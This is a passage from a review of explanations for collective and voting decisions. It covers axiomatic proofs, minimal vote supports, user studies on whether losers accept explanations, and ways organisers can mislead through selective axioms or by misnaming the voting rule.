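A profile's majority margins can serve as coordinates. The chatbot profile is then the point (1, 1, 5) in a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pair of policies. Each block settles the outcome along one direction, and adding copies of the block only moves further in that direction.

Suppose a proof used blocks from only two directions, which span a plane. The margins of a large random election almost certainly lie outside that plane. Peters and colleagues show that another voting rule then agrees with the Borda rule on all the blocks in the proof and still satisfies reinforcement, but returns a different outcome for that election, so the proof cannot have forced the outcome. By the same reasoning, a proof for m alternatives needs at least m(m − 1)/2 blocks for almost every large profile, exactly as many as the recipe may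 use.

| Alternatives | Blocks for a Borda outcome | Order m² | Order m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 40,000 | 200 |

The last two columns give orders of magnitude, and the actual number of steps is some fixed multiple of them. A group choosing among three policies could read the whole argument. With ten policies, a patient reader might manage it, and with 200, only a computer could check it. Peters and colleagues had a real case like the last one in mind, a pilot system that recommends which of several hundred non-profits should receive a food donation. It predicts how each stakeholder would rank the organisations and applies the Borda rule to the predictions. They call an explanation of quadratic length "a nonstarter" for this system. Even a short explanation would take the predicted rankings as given, so a stakeholder would need a separate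 explanation of why the system predicted that ranking for her.

The lower bound holds only for this type of axiom. In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the paper, one reviewer pointed out that an axiom listing the correct outcome of every profile would reduce each proof to one step. Nobody would find such a proof persuasive, but the example shows that a proof's length means little unless we also consider what its axioms assume. Peters and colleagues suggest that explanations based on the m Borda scores, instead of the margins, might need only about m steps, but they know of no suitable set of axioms.

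An earlier version of *Explainable Voting* gives explanations of order m for plurality. On the chatbot profile, two abc ballots and two bca ballots give a and b equal numbers of first places, so those two policies tie. The fifth ballot elects a, and by reinforcement a wins overall. The argument relies on an axiom that only first places matter, which supporters of b dispute. Another NeurIPS reviewer made the same complaint in general terms, and objected to a similar axiom behind the order-m explanations for approval voting, in which people mark every alternative they find acceptable.

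All these results concern complete, exact proofs, not approximate or only probably correct ones. Peters and colleagues considered looking for the shortest proof for a given profile, but standard search methods failed in their preliminary experiments.

### Explanations that cite votes

A participant who accepts the Borda rule may only want to know which votes made b win. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) answers this for rules that depend only on head-to-head comparisons. It splits an election into pairwise votes, each of which is one voter's preference between two alternatives. The five stakeholders cast three of these each, 15 in total. A minimal support is a set of pairwise votes that guarantees that an alternative wins, alone or jointly, however the remaining votes turn out. No vote can be removed from the set without losing that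 guarantee.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, do the same for defeats. They look for votes that prevent an alternative from winning, whatever the others are. For the chatbot under the Borda rule, the smallest sets are these:

| Question | Pairwise votes that settle it | Why they are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Why is b a winner? | Five for b over c, two for b over a, one for c over a (8 votes) | b has 7 points, and a can have at most 7 |
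| Why did a lose? | The same eight, and the other vote for c over a (9 votes) | b has 7 points, and a can have at most 6 |
| Why did c lose? | Five for b over c, one for a over c (6 votes) | c can have at most 4 points, and the average is 5 |

Explaining why policy c lost does not require naming the winner. The three policies share 15 points, so if one of them has fewer than 5, another must have more than 5. The same argument works for any alternative that scores below the average, but a higher-scoring loser such as policy a must be compared with a particular rival.

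Unlike the axiomatic explanations, these grow with the number of voters. With 1,000 voters and 200 alternatives, there are 19.9 million pairwise votes. The smallest support for a Borda winner contains at least 198,005 of them, and nearly all of them if all the alternatives are tied. The smallest set that explains a defeat contains at most 199,001. Both lists are too long to read, but the organisers could state the totals in a sentence and keep the votes for anyone who wants to check. A smaller set also leaves fewer records to confirm if auditors call participants back, as Contet and colleagues imagine.

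Rules that use only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and not its margin, give much shorter explanations. On the chatbot profile, the facts that a beats b and a beats c are enough to explain why Copeland's rule elects a. With 200 alternatives, explaining why Copeland's rule elects a Condorcet winner takes 199 such facts. Explaining any other winner can take up to 19,701, but 200 are always enough to explain why an alternative lost.

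### The smallest change that alters the result

Minimal supports treat each pairwise vote separately, even though the votes on one ballot have to form a ranking. An earlier paper, *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Scoring Rules in Voting* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2024), cites positions on the ballots instead. It borrows two ideas from research on explaining AI classifiers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of positions that guarantees the result, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of positions that could overturn the result if changed.

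Six of the 15 positions on the chatbot ballots form an abductive explanation. Three stakeholders rank c last, the other two rank b first, and one of those two ranks a last. Anyone who ranks c last gives b at least one point, so b has at least 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points. Policy a can get at most seven points, six from the first three ballots and one from the other two, and c can get at most two. Policy b is therefore at least tied for first place.

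A contrastive explanation is that if one of the two stakeholders who rank b over c over a had exchanged b and a, policy a would have won by 8 points to 5. No other exchange of two positions on a single ballot makes b lose, though some produce a tie. For example, if a stakeholder with the ranking abc exchanges b and c, a and b both finish on 6 points.

The same pair of positions shows how the two ideas are related. Any set of facts that guarantees b's victory has to include at least one of the positions in that exchange, because otherwise the exchange would still be possible. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They also showed that abductive explanations correspond to minimal unsatisfiable subsets, the same objects from which programs extract axiom-based justifications. The two approaches therefore use similar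 algorithms, one on axioms and the other on ballots.

For scoring rules, a computer can quickly find an abductive or contrastive explanation, but finding the smallest abductive one is harder. Under the Borda rule, the smallest abductive explanation grows at least in proportion to the number of voters.

A contrastive explanation of a collective decision seems to be equivalent to telling a rejected loan applicant what would have got her the loan. In their survey, Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues thought collective decisions could not be explained this way. But the applicant can try to raise her income, whereas a member of the chatbot majority learns only how close the result was and that somebody else would have had to vote differently. In a group of five, the explanation may also show her whose ballot to resent, which is a reason to be careful about publishing it.

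### Following the rule and defending it

The vote-based explanations take the voting rule as given. On the same five ballots, nine pairwise votes prove that alternative a loses under the Borda rule, while two majority results prove that a wins under Copeland's rule. Both proofs are correct, so a supporter of a who checks the nine votes can rule out a miscount but still needs an argument for the rule itself, such as the axiomatic argument for b.

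Axiom-based explanations, by contrast, can show that a decision is good without explaining how anyone reached it, which Contet and colleagues raise as a criticism of the axiomatic approach. For example, the Condorcet principle justifies choosing a, whether the organisers counted first places, used Copeland's rule or tossed a coin. Organisers who want to show that they followed the rule and that the result deserves acceptance therefore need both types of explanation.

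The recipe for the Borda rule comes closest to providing both a promise before the vote and an explanation after it. The Borda rule is the only one that satisfies all seven axioms, so organisers can promise in advance that the outcome will respect them. Peters and colleagues see the explanation as a way to show afterwards that the organisers kept this promise. The majority can still answer that the organisers promised the wrong things. One reviewer suspected that most people would be more convinced by seeing the scores added up, which experiments could test.

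### Lists of principles and projects

Many public consultations choose a set of options, such as the principles in a constitution or the projects in a city budget. A minority that loses every head-to-head contest can still expect part of that set. Proportionality axioms define how much, so organisers can answer the minority with figures from the ballots.

Suppose 1,000 people mark which of 275 statements they approve, and the organisers select 50, or one for every 20 people. Under an axiom called justified representation, the organisers may not omit a statement if at least 20 of its supporters approve nothing on the list. This is easy to check by counting, for each omitted statement, the supporters who approve no selected statement. But the guarantee is weak, because a list that includes one principle everyone approves, such as being polite, satisfies the axiom whatever the other 49 statements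 are.

A stronger version, EJR+, repeats the count at higher levels. It requires that, for every omitted statement and every whole number k from 1 to 50, fewer than 20k of the statement's supporters approve fewer than k of the selected statements. Suppose 100 people supported an omitted statement. If the list meets this standard, the organisers can tell these supporters that at least 81 of them approve one or more selected statements, at least 61 approve two or more, at least 41 three or more, at least 21 four or more, and at least one person five or more. On average, each of the 100 approves at least two selected statements. Checking the whole list takes 11,250 counts (225 omitted statements at 50 levels), which a computer can do almost instantly. With the anonymised ballots, a participant could check the counts for her own statement in a spreadsheet.

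The method of equal shares allows an even more concrete explanation. Contet and colleagues report that many participatory budgeting bodies are trying it out. It divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. If the city rejects an €18,000 cycle path, it might tell the supporters that they had only €14,000 left between them after paying for other projects they wanted. The method often leaves some money unspent, and this explanation does not cover how the city allocates the rest, which requires another method.

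These explanations cite votes, but they also rely on the norm that a group's influence should match its size. A group that accepts this norm can still be disappointed by what counts towards its share. In the example with 100 supporters, five principles that all 1,000 people approve would satisfy the guarantee for that group, even if it got nothing that it alone cares about.

Organisers would also have trouble applying such a guarantee to a constitution like the one Anthropic built from public input. Most participants voted on only a fraction of the statements, so organisers would have to estimate how many people supported each one. A proportional list could also include both of the opposing proposals about the common good, if each had enough supporters. A chatbot cannot follow both principles in the same answer, whereas a city can build a playground for one group and a cycle path for another.

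## Whether people accept the explanations

Experiments can test whether a losing participant finds any of these arguments convincing. Researchers have mostly tested reasons of a sentence or two, far shorter than a proof from axioms, and their results conflict.

### An election among cereal brands

In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) tested explanations for the result of a ranked vote. They recruited 465 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and placed each one in an election with 29 voters. The candidates were three cereal brands from a distant country, so that participants would have no favourites of their own. They assigned each participant a ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on the winner. A participant's second choice paid twice as much as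 the third, and the first choice would have paid four times as much, but it never won.

Participants saw how all 29 voters had ranked the brands and then learned the winner, but not the voting rule. One group of 158 got no reason for the result. Another 153 read three reasons written by other workers, and 154 read up to three reasons generated by a program. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated their satisfaction with the selection mechanism and whether the winner was "rightfully elected". Those who answered 1 or 2 to the second question could name a brand they thought should have won.

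The human-written reasons were costly. For each of six elections, 15 workers wrote three reasons apiece and another 20 picked the most convincing. The program needs none of this labour. It works from six criteria:

- first places
- last places
- Borda points
- head-to-head wins
- the largest vote against a candidate in any head-to-head contest
- the Bucklin score, which counts first places, then adds second places and so on until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters

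The program discards any criterion on which another candidate did better than the winner. For each remaining one, it adds up the winner's leads over all the other candidates and divides by the highest possible score, so that it can compare criteria measured on different scales. It then shows the top three. One election had these totals, with x, y and z standing for the brands:

| Brand | First places | First or second places | Last places | Borda points | Head-to-head wins |
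|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 19 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| y | 13 | 18 | 11 | 31 | 1 |
| z | 11 | 21 | 8 | 32 | 2 |

If z wins, it leads y by 1 Borda point and x by 8. These leads total 9, which divided by the maximum of 58 gives 0.16. On last places, z is ahead by 3 and 2, and 5 divided by 29 gives 0.17. The program therefore includes last places in its explanation and leaves out the Borda count. Almost all of z's Borda lead is over x, which was never a serious contender. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that one could instead measure the lead over the second-best candidate, which would avoid this distortion.

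Both types of explanation raised average satisfaction and acceptance, closing 13 to 22% of the gap between the scores without an explanation and a perfect 5. An average of 3, for example, would rise to between 3.26 and 3.44. The improvement was greater for participants whose last choice had won than for those whose second choice had. The generated reasons did about as well as the human-written ones on both ratings, but only the generated ones significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

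The study's design makes the size of the effect uncertain. Participants rated their satisfaction with a mechanism that nobody had described to them. The researchers also discarded the answers of anyone who said they were satisfied that their first choice had lost. They asked that question after showing the explanations, so they may have excluded some of the people whom an explanation had best reconciled to the loss.

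### Two winners from the same ballots

The researchers used two of their vote tables twice, announcing a different winner each time. For the table above, they told some participants that y had won and others that z had. Brand y had the most first places, but z led on the other five criteria, several of them narrowly. Brand z beat y 15 to 14 head to head and 32 to 31 in Borda points. In the second reused table, one brand led 12 to 10 in first places but lost to its rival 14 to 15 head to head and 30 to 31 in Borda points.

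When the brand with the most first places won, explanations did not improve satisfaction and improved acceptance only slightly. When its rival won, the improvements were the largest in the experiment. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues attribute this difference to people's familiarity with plurality voting. People expect the candidate with the most first places to win, so an explanation adds little, but they want to know why anyone else won. The program could give only one reason for the plurality winner and three for its rival. This probably matters less, because the human-written explanations always gave three reasons and did not help the plurality winner either.

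Some of the human-written reasons cited criteria on which the winner was not the best. The reasons for z cited its first-place votes, although y had more. For the plurality winner in the second table, workers cited head-to-head contests and the Bucklin score, but its rival was ahead on both. Participants had the full vote table, so some may have noticed, which would help explain why only the generated reasons reduced the demand for another winner. The experiment cannot settle this, because the two sets of reasons also differed in content, number and wording, and each combination of an election and a type of explanation had only about 26 participants.

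Organisers may be content if the losers accept a result. A loser also has reason to want her acceptance to be warranted, meaning that she would not have accepted the result if it had been unsound. Suppose 50% of losers accept a result when they get no explanation, whether or not it is sound. One explanation raises acceptance to 70% in both cases. Another raises it to 70% for sound results and lowers it to 30% for unsound ones. If sound and unsound results are equally common, the second explanation leaves average acceptance at 50%, but it is the only one that helps people tell sound results from unsound ones.

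Measuring this requires a standard for what counts as sound. In Boixel and Endriss's framework, a natural standard is the participant's own corpus, so her acceptance of an outcome is warranted if axioms she accepts force that outcome. The cereal experiment did not ask participants which criteria they accepted. It also did not announce a plainly bad winner, which in the table above would have been x, because x did worse than z on all six criteria. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues left such cases out because they thought it very unlikely that anyone would choose an outcome that inferior in practice. But announcing x with the strongest possible reasons for it would have shown whether explanations also make people accept a result they should reject.

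### Budgets, wages and rent

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked 180 students in Zurich to compare two ways of spending 60,000 Swiss francs on a list of 24 projects. One came from the usual "greedy" rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, and the other from the method of equal shares. Participants knew that both outcomes were based on simulated votes.

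Each participant rated the outcomes, saw one of three explanations, and then rated the outcomes again. The first explanation described how each rule works, in about 100 words and a diagram. The second showed, for each simulated voter, how much of the spending went to projects that voter had supported. The third compared the spending in each district and category with the number of voters who favoured it.

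After the explanations, the average fairness rating on a five-point scale rose from 3.61 to 3.93 for equal shares and barely changed for the greedy rule, from 2.99 to 2.97. The rating for equal shares rose most among people given a description of the rules, from 0.54 to 1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet only 49% of that group said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule.

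The greedy rule's rating rose from slightly negative to slightly positive among participants who saw how the benefits were spread across individual voters, but fell from about neutral to −0.31 among those who saw the spending by district and category. So an explanation can lower people's opinion of an outcome, as it sometimes must if acceptance is to be warranted. But both sets of figures were accurate and described the same outcomes, so whether the rating rose or fell depended on which figures the researchers chose to show.

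Yang and colleagues had no group that rated the outcomes twice without an explanation in between. Some of the change may therefore come from being asked again, though that would not explain why the three groups moved differently. Participants rated the greedy outcome as fairer when it funded more of the projects they had chosen, but there was no significant link between the two for equal shares. That is encouraging for organisers who hope that losers will recognise a fair result, although the participants were all students and had no stake in the simulated outcomes. The Swiss city of Aarau later used similar explanations in a real vote in 2023, describing equal shares on its website beforehand and publishing the spending by district afterwards.

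*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) tried out a co-designed budgeting procedure, and most participants accepted it as fair even though they did not always understand the details. They could trace their own contribution in a table of the results, but had little time to do so. One participant complained that the final results were "not particularly comprehensible".

*A User-Centric Exploration of Axiomatic Explainable AI in Participatory Budgeting* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2024) comes closer to the axiom-based approach. Its method treats axioms as constraints and accepts or rejects each possible budget according to whether it satisfies them. In a pilot study, users generally found the explanations helpful and thought the outcomes fairer. They preferred general explanations to counterfactual ones, which describe how the outcome could have been different. A pilot is weak evidence for either finding,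 and the preference for general explanations may not hold for people who didn't get the outcome they wanted. A survey by Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues describes an experiment by Mosca and Such on software that settles privacy conflicts over shared content. When the software's recommendation went against participants' own preferences, they found explanations of why it was better than the alternative more appealing than general descriptions.

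The survey also covers a study in which Nizri and co-workers used axioms to explain how to divide a payment among people who earn more together than apart. The Shapley value, a standard solution, pays each person the average of what she adds over all the orders in which the group could form. Suppose Ana can earn €60 alone, Ben can earn €20 alone, and together they earn €100. Ana adds €60 if she comes first and €80 if she comes second, so she gets €70 and Ben gets €30. Additivity, one of the axioms behind the Shapley value, lets an explainer split this problem into simpler ones. Ana keeps the €60 she could earn alone, Ben keeps his €20, and they share the extra €20 equally because neither could have earned it without the other. Nizri and co-workers used the same axiom to break a payment into parts, and their explanations convinced participants that the division was fair.

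The explanations in the payment study are similar to the axiomatic arguments for an election result, which also combine simple cases into a harder one. But the Shapley value satisfies all the properties that researchers usually require of a fair division, whereas no voting rule satisfies both the Condorcet principle and reinforcement. Participants therefore had no equally strong argument for a different outcome to consider.

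The usual axiom for dividing rent is envy-freeness, but a division can satisfy it and still seem plainly unfair. In an example from the survey, three housemates share a flat that costs $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the others at nothing. Charging the first housemate the whole $3 and the others nothing is envy-free, because she would gain nothing by moving to a free room she considers worthless. Charging everyone $1 is also envy-free and leaves each of them $2 better off. An organiser could truthfully tell the first housemate that the $3 charge satisfies the axiom, so a valid appeal to an axiom does not guarantee that she would be right to accept the division. The survey reports that Gal and co-workers dealt with this problem by choosing the envy-free division that is best for the worst-off housemate, and that they showed actual users of Spliddit how it compared with another envy-free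 division.

Seeing other people's results also affects whether people think a division is fair. In research by Lee and co-workers, also on Spliddit, participants who saw only their own outcome thought the division unfair, while those who saw everyone's preferences and outcomes thought it fair.

### Restaurants for a group of friends

The least favourable results come from research on group recommenders, which suggest a restaurant or film for several people at once. *Social Choice-based Explanations* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2020) compared several types of explanation and found that those that took account of all or most members' preferences did best on perceived fairness, perceived consensus and satisfaction.

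In *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023) doubted that explanations had caused a similar result that Tran and co-workers published in 2019. Participants in that study had judged the explanation and the aggregation rule together, so a high rating might have meant only that they liked the rule. To separate the two, Barile and colleagues added groups that saw a recommendation without an explanation, and asked everyone to rate the recommendation itself.

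In their first study, 399 people considered four friends who had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5.

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each participant saw one recommendation from one of five rules, with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a more detailed one. Restaurant B has the highest total rating, A has the highest minimum, and C has the highest single rating. Participants said whether the recommendation was fair to all group members and whether the group would agree on it and be satisfied with it.

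The explanations made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, but the rules did. With or without an explanation, participants rated the "most pleasure" rule well below all the others. That rule picks C because Alex gave it a 5, and an accurate explanation citing the highest individual rating did not persuade participants that C was a good choice for the group. This fits warranted acceptance better than most of the positive results do, although explanations are not much use if they also fail to change anyone's mind about good recommendations.

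In the second study, 288 participants did a harder task, with five friends, ten restaurants and six rules. The friends' tastes were similar, sharply divergent, split into two camps, or similar except for one outsider. Barile and colleagues expected explanations to help more in these cases, but again found no significant effect. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small one is still possible. The researchers set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing many hypotheses, but the main effect of explanations would not have been significant even at the usual threshold of 0.05. Its p-values ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 in the second study and from 0.71 to 0.87 in the first.

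Explanations did not help people understand the rules either. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gave 271 people similar restaurant problems in which one friend's tastes differed from everyone else's. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a sentence with a bar chart. After six practice rounds, they had to predict recommendations, spot wrong ones, and work out which change would alter a given recommendation. They also rated their own understanding.

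Neither type of explanation significantly improved the test scores or the self-ratings. The average test score was 72%, but participants did much worse on the questions about what would change the result. They answered 52% of these correctly without an explanation, 54% with a sentence and 53% with a sentence and a chart. Those questions probably matter most to someone who wants to know why she lost. Participants also rated their understanding lower after the test than before it, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on self-ratings alone.

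The practice rounds may have hidden some benefit of the explanations, because everyone saw six examples of the rule at work before the test. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that participants felt they understood enough from the ratings and earlier recommendations, so they paid little attention to anything else. The rule mattered more than the explanations, and participants who saw the rule that picks the restaurant with the highest minimum rating scored better on the test than those who saw approval voting, which counts how many friends rated a restaurant above 3.

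### When everyone loses

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied how willing people are to accept defeat on political questions. The 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each then saw a decision that went against them, along with the majority vote and a brief justification.

Before seeing the decision, 86 of the participants explored a map of other people's views. The researchers had recorded interviews with these people, and a language model had used the transcripts to predict how strongly each would support the proposal. Participants had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could hear them describe their experiences. The other 95 participants did not see the map.

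The map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and self-rated understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though that result was less certain (p = 0.06). Participants' support for the policies did not change measurably. They seem to have trusted the process more without coming to agree with its results, which political scientists call losers' consent.

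But the researchers had fixed the results in advance and selected the profiles on the map to match, so supporters and opponents of the $30 minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means that the same method raised trust in two opposite decisions, neither of which reflected a real majority. The extra trust was therefore not warranted acceptance, because it did not depend on how the group had actually voted.

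The map increased trust much less among people who had put more work into the process. About half the participants had given a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer beforehand. They felt more heard, but the map's effect on their trust was 0.53 lower, a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. One interviewee said that when a decision went her way "they must have listened", but that she would not feel heard if it didn't. If this pattern is general, the people who contribute most to a public consultation about an AI system may be the least willing to accept its result.

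Research on public administration also links explanation to trust. In arguing that losers need explanations, Contet and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Grimmelikhuijsen on how transparency about an algorithm affects the perceived trustworthiness of automated decisions. Measuring perceived trustworthiness cannot show whether the trust is deserved.

### Why the results differ

The cereal and restaurant experiments both compared people who saw short reasons based on aggregation rules with people who saw no reasons, but only the cereal experiment found an effect.

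One difference is what participants had at stake. The cereal participants lost part of a bonus, and explanations helped most when they had lost the most. The restaurant participants judged a stranger's dinner and weren't in the group themselves, so they had no disappointment for an explanation to relieve. Stakes cannot fully explain the results, since the people who had put the most effort into the minimum-wage experiment responded least to the map. Perhaps people stay open to reasons after losing a little money but look for flaws after losing on something they have argued for. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied the size of the loss and the effort invested separately.

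Familiarity with plurality voting explains more of the pattern. In the cereal experiment, reasons helped mainly when the winner did not have the most first-place rankings. In the first restaurant study, three of the five rules pick restaurant B, which is also the favourite or joint favourite of three of the four friends, so few people would need a reason for that choice. But the second restaurant study included less obvious cases, and explanations did not help there either.

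The questions also differed between studies. Whether a winner was "rightfully elected" depends on the standard used, and a reason can give participants a standard they had not considered. Participants who judged whether four friends would be satisfied with a restaurant could already see the friends' ratings, which mostly determine the answer. In the budgeting pilot, users said whether the explanations were helpful. People can find an explanation helpful even if it doesn't change their view of the outcome, so these answers are likely to be more favourable than the results of a comparison with people who got no explanation.

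In the cereal experiment, the generated reasons led to higher acceptance but lower satisfaction than the human-written ones in some cases, and in others the reverse was true. Yang and colleagues found that participants rated the method they understood less well as fairer. Satisfaction, understanding and acceptance evidently do not always rise and fall together, so an organiser who reports only one of them may give a misleading impression of the other two.

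### The full proofs

Apparently, no one has properly tested step-by-step proofs from axioms, such as the argument for policy b on the chatbot profile, with lay people. The cereal experiment used reasons generated from criteria related to axioms, but those reasons did not show that the criteria force the outcome. The 2022 survey by Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues, which lists how researchers had evaluated each method of explanation, records no user study for the voting work of Cailloux and Endriss, Boixel and Endriss, Nardi and colleagues, or Peters and colleagues. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) said that how individuals evaluate such explanations "remains mainly unstudied", and that the explanations' framing, length and order might affect people's judgments.

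The online tool for displaying proofs lets users rate them, and Endriss asked for ratings when he announced the tool in May 2022. It is unclear whether his group in Amsterdam has published any results. The ratings would come from volunteers, many of them probably researchers who saw the announcement on an academic mailing list. These ratings could suggest which proofs are easier to read, but not whether a proof makes people who lost more likely to accept the result.

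None of these experiments involved people whose preferences had helped shape an AI system. The two large consultations described earlier, by Anthropic and OpenAI, each had about 1,000 participants, so recruiting enough people for such an experiment seems feasible.

The chatbot profile would make a good test case because it has a valid justification for each of two policies. Participants would first mark the axioms they accept, then be assigned a ranking of the policies and a bonus that depends on which one wins. Some would then be told that policy a had won, and others that policy b had. Within each group, some would see only the vote totals, some a correct proof, and some a proof with a faulty step. If the faulty proof produced as much acceptance as the correct one, people would be responding to the appearance of rigour. If the correct proof increased acceptance mainly among participants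 who had already accepted its axioms, their acceptance would be justified by their own standards.

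## How the explaining party can mislead

A participant can catch a faulty step in a justification from axioms by checking it line by line or having a computer check it. Checking helps less if the organisers leave out an equally good argument for another outcome, misdescribe the voting rule, give each participant a different reason, or let a language model overstate what a correct proof shows.

### Choosing the axioms after the vote

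Suppose the company that runs the chatbot wants policy b, perhaps because b is less likely to cause controversy. After seeing the five rankings, it publishes the six-axiom argument for b and does not mention that the Condorcet principle justifies policy a in one step. The stakeholders could check the published argument carefully and find no mistake. The program that Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues tested was similarly selective, dropping every criterion on which the winner trailed.

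Software makes this kind of selection easy. The user of Boixel and Endriss's program enters the outcome she wants to justify, so the company could try all seven possible outcomes and see which ones it can defend. By their coherence theorem, a single normative basis cannot support both a and b, but the company can switch to different axioms. Boixel and Endriss consider this flexibility a strength, because different voting rules also elect different winners. A company that has not committed itself to a voting rule can use this flexibility to change the winner, but the election committee in their professional society cannot, because the society's statutes have already fixed the rule.

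The seven axioms used so far give the company little freedom over which outcome to justify. On the chatbot profile, it can justify only a if its basis includes the Condorcet principle, and otherwise only b, the Borda outcome. It cannot justify c or any of the four possible ties. By the same reasoning, in any election with a Condorcet winner, these axioms can justify only that winner or the Borda outcome.

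This protection disappears if the company also writes the corpus. It could add the axiom "if the voters disagree about their first choice, c wins". This axiom is nontrivial because some voting rules satisfy it, and it justifies c in one step even though all five stakeholders prefer b to c. The argument meets all four conditions in the definition of a justification, so ruling it out requires a judgment about which axioms belong in the corpus.

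Explanations of AI classifiers have a similar weakness. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a provider that wants its explanations to be impossible to contest. The paper argues that explaining a decision afterwards is ambiguous enough that the provider can succeed, for example by choosing the explanation method, settings or reference data that suit it.

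Organisers would have less discretion if a fixed method selected the explanation. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) studies such methods for elections that choose a set of candidates. Each explanation gives every voter an imaginary budget. The voters who approve of a winning candidate together pay one unit for that candidate. The supporters of a losing candidate may have at most one unit left over in total. Many combinations of budgets and payments can meet these conditions. For instance, if two voters both approve only the same winner, one explanation might attribute the result entirely to one of them, while another might attribute it equally to both.

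Boehmer and colleagues propose axioms for the explanation method, such as respecting symmetries between voters. Their preferred method satisfies all of these axioms except one, which they prove incompatible with three of the others. The method must also produce an explanation for any set of winners, however the organisers chose them. Unequal budgets in the explanation can reveal that the result favours some voters. Revealing this may be the method's more valuable feature, because a program that searches for a justification of a given outcome can only produce arguments for that outcome or nothing.

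### Naming the wrong rule

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) models a decision as a profile x, a rule f and an outcome y = f(x), and defines a statement about the decision as deceptive if it implies that any of the three was different. By this definition, the company can say "these six axioms support b" without deceiving anyone, because the statement is true and implies nothing about the rule it used. But "we chose b because of these six axioms" implies that the company followed a rule that satisfies them. If the company would have chosen b regardless of the ballots, its real rule violates neutrality and faithfulness, so the statement is deceptive. The definition therefore does not cover the selective use of axioms in itself, although that can mislead people just as badly.

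Whether a deception matters to a participant depends on her standard for accepting decisions. Abramowitz and Mattei model this standard as an "axiom", a condition that every possible decision either obeys or violates. An axiom can concern a particular decision as well as a rule. A decision is transparent to her if she has enough information to tell whether it obeys her standard. A deceptive statement is material to her if the real decision violates her standard but the decision the statement implies obeys it, or vice versa.

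Participants can often see the ballots and the outcome but not the rule, because one election does not show what would have happened with other ballots. Naming the wrong rule therefore gives a false account of those hypothetical elections. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception, and illustrate it with organisers who use Black's rule but describe it as "the Borda rule".

Suppose two more stakeholders join the original five, and both rank c over a over b. Policy a now beats b by 5 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule uses the Borda scores, which are 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. The organisers announce that a has won under the Borda rule. That is true, but a supporter of b would conclude that b lost because of the two newcomers, since the Borda rule elects b without them. In fact, Black's rule would have elected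 a even without the newcomers, because a was the Condorcet winner among the original five.

The deception is material if she believes the organisers must use the Borda rule, because she will think the decision meets her standard when it does not. It is immaterial if she only requires the policy with the highest Borda score to win. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the deception in either case.

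An AI developer could make the same kind of false statement by saying that its reward model "applies the Borda rule". This implies that if every rater preferred one answer to another, the preferred answer would get the higher score. Ge and colleagues showed that reward models that share parameters between answers do not guarantee this. The developer might believe the statement, but the definition does not require intent to deceive.

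*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a provider that lies about its automated decisions to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. An online service can make a discriminatory decision, then build a harmless model that gives the same answer for that one person and explain that model instead. The paper proves that the user cannot detect this from a single explanation, because the explanation fits everything she can see. She would have to send more requests and look for answers that contradict one another, and the paper finds that this has a low chance of success in practical settings.

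A participant in a public consultation may be in a worse position, because she usually sees one set of ballots and cannot rerun the process with others. But the organisers have fewer harmless rules to choose from if they must respect certain axioms. For example, no rule that satisfies the Pareto principle elects c on the chatbot profile. A valid proof can therefore rule out some false accounts, but only an audit of the process could show which of the remaining rules the organisers used.

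### Rules that violate their own standard

Organisers can also commit counterfactual deception by accident. Suppose a group agrees to use Copeland's rule when there is a Condorcet winner and the Borda rule otherwise. Its decisions will be those of Black's rule, so it never really uses either rule it names. Abramowitz and Mattei call the general problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. A standard may determine an outcome for every profile, yet the rule that produces those outcomes may make decisions that violate the standard.

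Their smallest example has two profiles and two possible outcomes, which allow four rules.

| Rule | Outcome on profile 1 | Outcome on profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | a | a |
| f2 | a | b |
| f3 | b | a |
| f4 | b | b |

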